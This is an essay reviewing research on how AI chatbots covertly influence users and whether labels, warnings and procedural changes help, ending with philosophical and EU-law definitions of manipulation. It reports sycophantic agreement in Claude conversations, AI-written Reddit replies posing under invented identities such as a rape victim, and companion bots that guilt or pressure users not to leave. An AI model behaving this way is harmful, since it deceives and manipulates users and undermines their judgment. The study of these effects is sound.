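The researchers ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is almost true by definition, because the classifier recognised such cases largely by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me".

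Sharma and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that people's beliefs can become distorted without their awareness. This is plausible, but the ratings measure only satisfaction. The woman who asked about her partner may know that chatbots tend to agree with people and enjoy the agreement anyway. Nobody asked her whether she had noticed a slant. Her failure to mention one is as hard to interpret as the data analysts' failure to mention the agent when they justified their choices.

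A log also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot made users more certain of their beliefs. Many users arrived with a suspicion and asked the chatbot to confirm it. They might have become just as sure of it after talking to a friend or thinking about it alone. A randomised experiment could test this by giving some users a less agreeable version of the chatbot.

Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because each log covers a single conversation and people who later regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But classification errors could also make the figures too high.

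The users knew they were talking to an AI and could read everything it wrote, but they would struggle to notice its slant toward agreement from one conversation. If the woman's partner described the same quarrel to the same chatbot, he might well hear that he was right too. She would need to read both conversations to discover that the chatbot's answer depended on who was asking.

Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask questions such as "am I wrong?" and accept the answers with little pushback. Users do start these exchanges, but someone who asks "am I wrong?" is asking for a judgment, and may take the reply as one even if the chatbot would have reassured almost anyone.

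Companies could make the problem worse by training their models on users' approval. To test this, the researchers used a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer and is used to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected responses included about as many harmful ones as random selection would have. Training with such a model would therefore not obviously strengthen the behaviour, but it would not remove it either.

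The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, particularly from about June. The researchers cannot say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have given people fewer simple failures to complain about, which would increase the share of personal conversations in the feedback even if such conversations were no more common.

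Anthropic supplied the data, and its models did the rating. In an article on independent research, the company acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions". Anthropic has since piloted a programme in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude usage data.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025). In April 2025, its moderators told members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers had posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts (Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

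The researchers concealed that an AI had written the replies and told nobody on the forum about the experiment. Some accounts had invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The news site 404 Media reports that a second AI searched people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, to tailor the replies to them.

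Everybody who replies on this forum is trying to change the poster's mind, so the intent to persuade was open, but the source of the replies was hidden. This matters most for the replies that used invented identities. When a stranger writes that he survived abuse and holds a certain view, his experience is part of the argument, and here the experience was made up. Even a reader who examined the reasoning carefully would have given weight to false testimony.

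The AI posted more than 1,700 replies, according to PC Gamer, and they were reportedly three to six times as persuasive as those of human users. This is weak evidence about the effect of concealment, because the researchers never disclosed the AI's authorship in a comment, so there are no openly labelled replies to compare with. The human baseline is also weak, since people on a forum write anything from careful essays to one-line jokes, while the software wrote every reply to persuade. Forum members award a "delta" to comments that change their view, but a reader of Retraction Watch objected that a delta often means only that somebody found an argument compelling. Nobody followed up with the posters to see whether their opinions had lasted.

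The design had one advantage over a laboratory, which is that people who don't know they are in an experiment cannot adjust their answers to please the experimenter.

For the same reason, they could not consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had also harmed the forum, because members would now wonder whether they were debating with bots. The moderators pointed out that they regularly help researchers who ask first. They contrasted the study with OpenAI's research on persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and did not experiment on its members.

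The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal.

The team did not publish a full paper. The moderators had asked the university to block publication, but it replied that it had no power to do so and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. By 30 April, the preliminary write-up was no longer publicly available from the researchers' link. Reddit had also announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media. Presumably the team held the results back because of the outcry and the legal threat. Without a full paper, other researchers cannot properly check the claimed effect,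 so it should carry little weight.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

The experiment with sponsored e-books used a chatbot instructed to push a product. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a different arrangement. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. They may appear for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can switch them off in return for lower usage limits.

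Advertisements in ChatGPT appear in a separate box below the answer, with a label that initially read "Sponsored". By late June, OpenAI had shortened the label to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right-hand side, according to the trade publication SEO Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026). OpenAI does not allow political advertising and keeps advertisements away from conversations about politics or personal health.

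OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot alter or rank ChatGPT's answers, which come from a system separate from the one that runs advertisements. If so, ChatGPT's advertising resembles the version of the e-book experiment in which the chatbot listed sponsored books first but did not argue for them, and few readers changed their choice. But the answers can still affect which advertisements users see, because OpenAI's software chooses advertisements partly by the content of the current conversation. With personalisation on, it can also use ChatGPT's responses, past chats and stored memories.

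Suppose that a man asks how to bake bread in a small kitchen. ChatGPT recommends a cast-iron pot, and an advertisement for one appears underneath. No advertiser has touched the answer, and the label is in plain view. He may still give the brand some of the trust he has in the advice, or not realise that a chat from last month helped to select it. (He can open a menu to see why the advertisement appeared.)

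The help page states a policy and contains no evidence on what users notice. Researchers could test part of the promise from outside by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting the brands in the answers. This test would miss any commercial slant that affected all accounts equally. To find out whether the labels work, researchers would need to ask users which parts of the screen an advertiser had paid for.

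### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what these characters write when a user tries to leave. Software can easily recognise these moments because many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations, more than half did.

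The researchers then collected 200 replies to a farewell from each of six popular apps. They had the language model GPT-4o, rather than real users, chat with the app for four exchanges and then send a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. It did in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies.

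It is less clear whether the companies intended this. De Freitas and colleagues point to the financial incentive and to the contrast with Flourish, but Flourish is only one app. Character.ai offers millions of characters created by its users, and a language model can learn clinging farewells from the romantic fiction in its training data. The audit establishes a slant in the replies, but evidence that the companies intended it would have to come from their instructions or training methods.

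To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. The chatbot gave one of six fixed replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | – |
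| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4% |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 33% |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 11% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6% |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 21% |

The last column comes from a sample of 250 people who sent at least one more message. Three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as if they didn't want to hurt the chatbot's feelings. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave.

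Few people could have missed the manipulation when a chatbot wrote that it was grabbing them by the arm, and one participant answered, "Are you threatening me?" Chatbots kept people longest, and drew the fewest objections, when they promised one more thing to say. This can work well without seeming strange because friends also remember things to say as they part. In the e-book experiment, by contrast, the strongest persuasion was also the easiest to detect. However, the chatbot researchers counted objections, which may miss people who recognised the trick but were still curious.

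The experiment shows that these replies delay people's leaving by a minute or so after a first meeting with a chatbot, but not how they affect someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. That person may feel more guilt about leaving, or may have learned to ignore the pleading.

### What users recognise as manipulation

In interviews, researchers can ask people what they noticed and how they interpreted it, which logs don't record. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that mislead or pressure users. The researchers applied the term to chatbot replies that steer people toward beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not anyone designed the replies to do so.

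The researchers identified eleven patterns from earlier studies and 482 reported incidents involving chatbots. These included excessive flattery, agreement regardless of the facts, needlessly long replies, favouring a brand, political steering and posing as a doctor or lawyer. For each pattern they wrote a scenario with two versions of a chatbot's reply, one containing the pattern and one neutral. Participants compared the two versions in a video interview of 60 to 90 minutes. The study invitation had not mentioned manipulation.

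Participants readily objected when a reply broke a clear rule, for example by claiming professional authority, starting sexual role play or prying into private matters. They also noticed commercial motives, overconfidence and replies that got in the way of what they wanted to do. They more often overlooked politeness, flattery and wordiness, or accepted them as normal for chatbots.

One reason may be that flattery has no clear boundary, since praise for a good question shades gradually into praise for a bad one, whereas a chatbot either claims to be a doctor or doesn't. People also expect warmth from anyone who serves them, so they don't suspect a waiter who compliments their choice of dish. Flattery also rarely slows down a task, whereas an intrusive question interrupts it. Participants were more likely to miss such cues when they were concentrating on the task, or when they relied on the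 AI and doubted their own judgment. Some recognised a pattern and liked it anyway because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. This fits the high ratings that Claude's users gave to conversations in which it may have agreed too readily.

The sample was small. All the participants were aged 18 to 29, most used chatbots at least several times a week, and many studied computing or design, so they probably knew more about chatbots than most people do. They also saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, which must have made the difference easier to see. People probably recognise less in ordinary use, where there is only one reply, than the participants did in these interviews. However, someone who uses the same chatbot for months may come to know its habits better than a reader of short scenarios can.

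Users can describe a manipulative reply only if something about it struck them, and the researchers took their examples from incidents that somebody had noticed and reported, so these accounts miss any influence that nobody recognised. The paired scenarios partly solve this problem, because the researchers knew which reply contained the pattern and could record when a participant missed it. But they could test only patterns they already knew about. The participants were also judging prepared examples, so when they missed a compliment, the result shows that they did not see it as manipulative, but not whether it would have changed what they believed or did.

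## Whether warnings, labels and changes in procedure reduce the influence

If people don't notice how an AI's suggestions influence them, an obvious remedy is to tell them. That could mean telling them any of several different things, which people often treat as a single remedy called transparency. Suppose a company that owns car parks pays the vendor of the woman's email assistant, and its completions are slanted against the congestion charge. The vendor could do any of the following.

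- Label the grey text as AI-made. She learns the source of the words, which she knew already. The label would be more useful to the colleague who receives her email.
- Disclose the sponsor. She can now guess the aim, but not which completions the payment affected.
- Warn her that the completions lean against the charge. She learns about the slant, whether or not anyone paid for it.
- Change the procedure, for example by asking her to write down her own view before the completions start. She learns nothing about the assistant, but she has an opinion of her own to compare with its suggestions.

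Any of these could make people notice more, or make the suggestions influence them less, and one doesn't guarantee the other.

### Labels on AI-written text

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Participants said how strongly they supported a policy, read a message in favour of it written by GPT-4o, and then rated their support again. The team chose policies on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author.

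The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). Even a reduction of 1.73 points would be less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Of the participants shown the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, so the result can't be explained by people overlooking the label.

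The experiment may understate what a plainer label would do, because the words "expert AI model" could add authority and 31% of the people who saw no label already thought that the author was an AI. Still, the label's small effect isn't surprising, because GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence, and a fact about the price of imported medicines is equally relevant whoever writes it. A reader also cannot tell from the label whether the message left out facts on the other side.

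Some earlier studies seem to contradict this result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But people can judge an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion. In another experiment in the survey, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use it.

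### Defaults that people know about

Disclosing an interest has not worked much better in experiments with chatbots. Most of the steering remained despite "Sponsored" labels on e-books and a notice about the bank's bonus. Older experiments on defaults, which are options that take effect unless a person chooses another, help to explain why. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that such devices "typically work best in the dark", which implies that disclosure should weaken them.

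Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested this with a form for stating which medical treatments a person would want near death. The participants were highly educated volunteers, and their choices were hypothetical. The form came with answers already ticked, which favoured comfort for some participants and prolonging life for others. The researchers disclosed this either before or after people filled in the form. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the share who preferred comfort, averaged across five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

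| When people learned about the default | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 pp |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 pp |
| After choosing, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 pp |

Disclosure may have weakened the default's effect, but more than half of it remained. The defaults had no clear effect on answers to the more general question of whether comfort or a longer life was the main goal. More than three quarters of participants chose comfort whichever box was ticked, presumably because they already knew what they wanted.

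Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, gave 498 students €10 each and let them donate any part of it to a climate fund. Students who saw no default gave €1.82 on average, and those who saw a preselected donation of €8 gave €2.95. The average was €3.04 when the preselected donation came with a notice that the default "might have an influence on your decision". Explaining the default's purpose made no clear difference either. The experiment rules out only reductions larger than about half of the default's effect, based on a rough confidence interval calculated from the spread of the donations.

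A person who keeps a default after learning about it isn't necessarily making a mistake. She may not care much about the choice, may have considered the option and found that she likes it, or may assume that whoever set the default had a good reason. The last explanation cannot apply to the medical form, because the notice said that other participants had received the opposite default. Laziness cannot explain the answers on the second form, where everyone had to tick something. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have led people to think of reasons in its favour, and learning about the default does not make those reasons any weaker.

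Still, arbitrary assignment to one form or the other changed the stated end-of-life wishes of about 11 people in 100, even after they knew about it. Disclosure let them object, but it could not show them what they would have chosen with the other form.

An official who sets a default for people's benefit can tell them about it without losing much of its effect, and *Transparent by choice* even reports that disclosure increased compliance with online defaults. The same results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect customers from a seller.

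### Warnings at the moment of steering

A general warning about bias did not measurably protect the people who wrote with a slanted assistant. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning. Their software monitors a conversation with a chatbot and uses an animated dog to alert the user when a reply seems to contain a dark pattern, such as flattery or favouring a brand.

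The 150 participants planned a trip and did research for a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to use dark patterns. One group had no help. Two groups received a briefing on these patterns in advance, and two received alerts during the conversation. Within each pair, one group also had to write a response before continuing.

Participants without help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who received alerts but did not have to respond to them followed 53.7%, and this was the only version that made a statistically significant difference. Those who had to respond to each alert followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure.

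The alerts did not make people report more manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies themselves, but 80% never flagged one that contained a dark pattern, and the groups did not differ significantly in how aware of manipulation they said they had been. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. This is plausible, but participants may have seen no point in flagging a reply that an alert had already flagged. They could also tell from the alerts which recommendations the researchers considered bad, and may have avoided those for that reason.

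With about 30 people in each group, the reduction of 18 percentage points is imprecise. The figure also covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the alerts put people off good ones. That is a risk because monitoring software makes mistakes. The same paper cites an experiment in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information. It also cites evidence that people get used to repeated warnings and stop heeding them, which is unlikely to show up in a single session.

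In five studies with 7,286 people, also cited there, training helped people identify emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true claims from false ones unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

### Answering before the AI does

If an AI's answer acts as an anchor, people could protect themselves by answering before they see it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment.

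The AI gave each finding a confidence score and added a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. A finding with a score of 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one with 59%, so a jump in diagnoses at 60% must come mostly from the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start and 11 points for those who gave their own answer first.

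Answering first therefore reduced the AI's influence, but it did so whether the AI was right or wrong. Among the findings with the most reliable correct answers, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and fell from 96% to 94% when it was right. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, and w is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the procedure improves overall accuracy only if

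4w > 2(1 − w)

that is, if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings and outperformed the radiologists, so the procedure would have done more harm than good.

The procedure took no extra time on average, which surprised the researchers. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI contradicted them. Their first answers may have become a new anchor. In another diagnosis experiment, however, participants often changed their first answers when an AI contradicted them.

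*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several procedures meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

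The procedures reduced the share of people who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. Yet they barely changed accuracy over all the questions, which was 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with the procedures. The reason must be that people also rejected more good advice. With three wrong suggestions in every twelve questions, the accuracy r on the other nine follows from

overall accuracy = (3 × accuracy when the AI was wrong + 9 × r) / 12

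When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% with the procedures. People who had no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same questions. When the AI was right, accuracy works out to about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with the procedures.

Participants found the procedures more complex than immediate suggestions. People who trusted or liked a version of the system more also tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, which gives companies little reason to choose the safer design. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient, and the gap appeared only on the full task, which also required a substitute.

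Forced reflection has not always worked in later studies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three such procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In their own experiment, requiring a response did not help either. It is unclear how far these results apply to the email assistant. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers, and there is no single right way to finish a half-written sentence.

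### Listing reasons against the suggestion

Warnings and prizes did little against anchors in the laboratory, but asking people to argue against the anchor has had some success. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) describes an experiment in which a researcher took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and car dealers. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, and asked each for an estimate. The experts who heard the higher figure gave estimates 1,043 marks higher on average. When the researcher first asked for arguments against his figure, the gap was 347 marks, and the anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16.

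Part of this may have another cause. To make his question sound natural, the researcher said that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low), so the experts heard a second opinion that contradicted the first. Some may also have hesitated to contradict a customer until he invited them to.

In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two German politicians after seeing percentages that they believed were random. Listing arguments moved the estimates in whichever direction the arguments pointed, without significantly changing the effect of the anchor. The method therefore seems to work by adding an influence in the opposite direction. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that it can make an accurate judgment worse if there was no distortion to correct. If £15 a day is a fair fee, a woman who lists only reasons why it is too high will make her estimate worse.

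### Changing the system instead of the user

The remedies so far do not change the slanted system itself. A company could instead have one model give advice and a second system add advertisements once the answer is complete. The advising model would receive the customer's question and the catalogue, but no information about who pays for advertising. OpenAI says it keeps ChatGPT's answers and advertisements separate in this way.

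None of the experiments described here compares a separated system with a combined one. The best indirect evidence comes from the e-book shop experiment, where far more people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot argued for it than when it only listed the book first. If separation kept sales arguments out of the advice, it should remove most of that difference, far more than the labels removed. But a company could still train the advising model on conversations that ended in a purchase, and the model might then learn to favour profitable products without receiving a list of sponsors.

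Outsiders can look for such a slant with matched prompts, which are pairs of questions that differ in one detail. They might ask for a hotel recommendation 200 times with hotel A marked as a sponsor and 200 times with hotel B marked instead. If the system recommends A in 60% of the first set and 45% of the second, the estimated effect of sponsorship is 15 percentage points, give or take about 10 due to chance variation in the answers. The same method works for slants that nobody paid for. A tester could describe a couple's quarrel from the woman's side in some prompts and from the man's in others, and count how often the chatbot agrees with whoever is asking.

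There is good evidence that comparisons of this kind can reveal a slant that individual users would struggle to see. By assigning sponsorship at random, the e-book researchers found that the chatbot attached more caveats to a book when it was not sponsored. But testers find only the slants they look for. For example, prompts about sponsored hotels would miss a chatbot that favours expensive hotels whether or not they are sponsored. Unequal answers are also not always a fault, since an accurate system should treat two claims differently if one has better evidence. These tests measure only what the system writes, so users benefit only if the company corrects the slant or they choose another system.

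## When philosophers and lawmakers call an influence hidden

A company that finds a slant in its assistant may not have a duty to correct it. People overlook many influences that do them no wrong, such as the music in a café, so philosophers and lawmakers have tried to define which hidden influences are objectionable. Philosophers mostly discuss these as manipulation, and the European Union (EU) has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2025. Whether the systems in the experiments count as manipulative depends on the definition.

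### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weakness may be a bias such as anchoring, a strong emotion, or a lack of information.

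Their argument compares hidden influence with persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades a woman offers her arguments or incentives and leaves the choice to her. Someone who coerces her leaves her only one acceptable option, but she knows this and can explain afterwards why she gave in. In both cases she understands what the other person wants and can take it into account. If he hides his influence, she can do neither, and she carries out his plan while believing the decision was hers.

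Suppose a man loves martinis but agrees that he shouldn't drink. His friends wave martinis in front of him until he takes one. On this view, they have tempted him but not manipulated him, because he could see what they were doing. Other friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will come across them. He stays sober, which he thinks is better, but these friends have manipulated him. Manipulation therefore requires that somebody meant to hide the influence, but it doesn't require a false statement or a bad result.

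The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what someone must reveal for an influence to stop being hidden. For example, a government that prints shocking pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology of disgust to smokers. Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden, because people's usual assumptions would mislead them. This answer works well for chatbots, because a customer usually assumes that an adviser is trying to help her, and in the experiment with investment funds that assumption was false.

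### Manipulation in the open

*(Online) Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. Klenk borrows the case of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another of Klenk's cases, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and why companies do it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

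Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that these people either could not resist, in which case they were coerced, or could resist and acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits the daughter very well. Coercion would leave her no acceptable option, but she still has one, and saying that she acted on a bad reason omits her father's part in it.

Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride to sell him a more expensive model, and the customer sees through it. If manipulation is successfully hidden influence, the salesman didn't manipulate this customer, although he did exactly what he does with customers who fall for it. Klenk thinks the definition should depend on what the salesman does, not on what the customer notices. The definition also suggests that victims may be at fault for not paying attention,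 and it encourages governments to educate the public when they could regulate sellers.

This argument is weaker than the cases. A defender can distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from a manipulative practice, which is any method that a reasonable person would expect to succeed. On that distinction, the salesman used a manipulative practice on both customers, and a law can forbid it.

In Klenk's own definition, one person acts manipulatively toward another if

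(a) he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and

(b) he doesn't care whether the method reveals to her the reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

To apply Klenk's view, we can ask whether the influencer would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see why they might want to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word "careless" because it made manipulators sound lazy, when many of them plan with great care. He now calls his account the indifference view.

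Klenk accepts that the definition makes much ordinary selling manipulative, along with many of the ways parents handle small children. He replies that "manipulation" is a neutral term and that some manipulation is permissible. This is consistent, but a further theory is needed to determine which manipulation is wrong, which is what most people wanted to know about chatbots.

Klenk also doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons at all, since most of them cannot even grasp causes. Today's language models easily produce relevant reasons, so the question is now whether a model offers a reason because the reason is good or because the model's training rewarded replies that people liked.

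### Faulty beliefs, attention and emotions

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a person's attention if she gives too much of it to something that matters less for her choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago does all of this to Othello, leaving him with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and unjustified jealousy.

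The point about attention makes this view useful for studying AI suggestions, because most suggestions are true. When the email assistant completes the woman's sentences about the congestion charge only with mentions of harm to shops, it gives her no false belief, but it may lead her to think too much about the shops and too little about the buses.

Philosophers disagree about whose standard decides that a mental state is faulty. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's standard, while others use an objective one. By the objective standard, a salesman who sincerely believes that a useless vitamin pill works is manipulating his customers, even though he is honest by his own standard. The influencer's standard is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it isn't clear that a chatbot has its own view about, for example, how much attention a book's slow beginning deserves.

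Pressure is also a problem for Noggle's account. A teenager can nag his parents for a new phone without hiding what he wants or giving them any false belief or unsuitable emotion, yet many people would call this manipulation. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

### Nudges and the publicity test

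A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive change in how options appear that is meant to lead people to better choices. A surgeon who thinks a patient needs an operation might say 90% of patients survive it, knowing that fewer patients would agree to it if she said 10% die. Some defenders of nudges argue that this can't be manipulative, because she has to phrase the figure one way or the other.

Some framing may be unavoidable, but people can still be to blame for the framing they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded underground train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

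Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges, borrow a publicity test from the philosopher John Rawls. An institution should not use a method that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public, though it doesn't have to announce the method every time. The surgeon might pass by explaining that quoting death rates instead of survival rates frightens people away from operations they need. A shop would find it harder to defend a chatbot that finds fault with the books nobody pays the shop to sell.

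The test depends on what the influencer does, so the result is the same however alert the customer is. It is also less demanding than it may seem, since in experiments defaults kept much of their effect after researchers told people about them. Its weakness is that the result depends on how precisely the influencer describes the method. The same shop could say that its chatbot "highlights offers from our partners", which sounds harmless, so the test's strictness depends on how precise a description the company can be forced to give.

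### Subliminal techniques in plain view

A law that banned only traditional subliminal techniques, meaning cues too brief or faint to perceive, would hardly affect chatbots, because users can read their text.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a broader definition by Bermúdez and colleagues, from a paper of the same year. In their view, a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence someone's behaviour and the person is likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things:

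- that somebody is trying to influence her,
- how the influence works, or
- what it does to her decisions, or to the way she forms values and beliefs.

Under this definition, a sentence that someone reads and understands can be a subliminal technique if they don't realise how it affects their opinion. This fits the evidence on writing assistants, whose users could read every suggestion but denied being influenced by them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that people can be aware of a stimulus and still be manipulated by it.

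But the definition is very broad. Few listeners could say how a good speech influences them, so by the second point alone, most speeches, charity appeals and road safety campaigns would count as subliminal. A law could adopt the definition only if the law's other conditions separated the harmful cases from the rest.

It would also be hard to prove in court that a chatbot uses subliminal techniques, according to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), because users are consciously aware of an ordinary written conversation and researchers still doubt that such techniques work. This is a serious obstacle under the traditional definition, but under the broader one, randomised experiments like those on writing assistants could provide evidence.

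### The ban in Article 5(1)(a)

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of the following conditions hold, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses.

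1. Technique. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The Act does not define these terms.
2. Objective or effect. The aim or the result is a material distortion of the behaviour of a person or group. A company can therefore break the law without meaning to distort anything, although the word "purposefully" in the first condition makes it unclear how far this goes.
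3. Impaired judgment. The distortion comes about because the system appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. A different decision. People decide something that they would not otherwise have decided.
5. Significant harm. The decision causes significant harm to that person, to somebody else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Randomised trials provide good evidence for the fourth of these conditions. A regulator with data like those from the e-book experiment could show that people had decided differently, although a single customer could not show that she was one of them. The third condition is harder to test, because a chatbot that tells people only true things may leave them better informed and still lead them to a worse choice. Researchers have rarely measured the fifth, and in most of the experiments the consequences of a bad choice were trivial by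 design.

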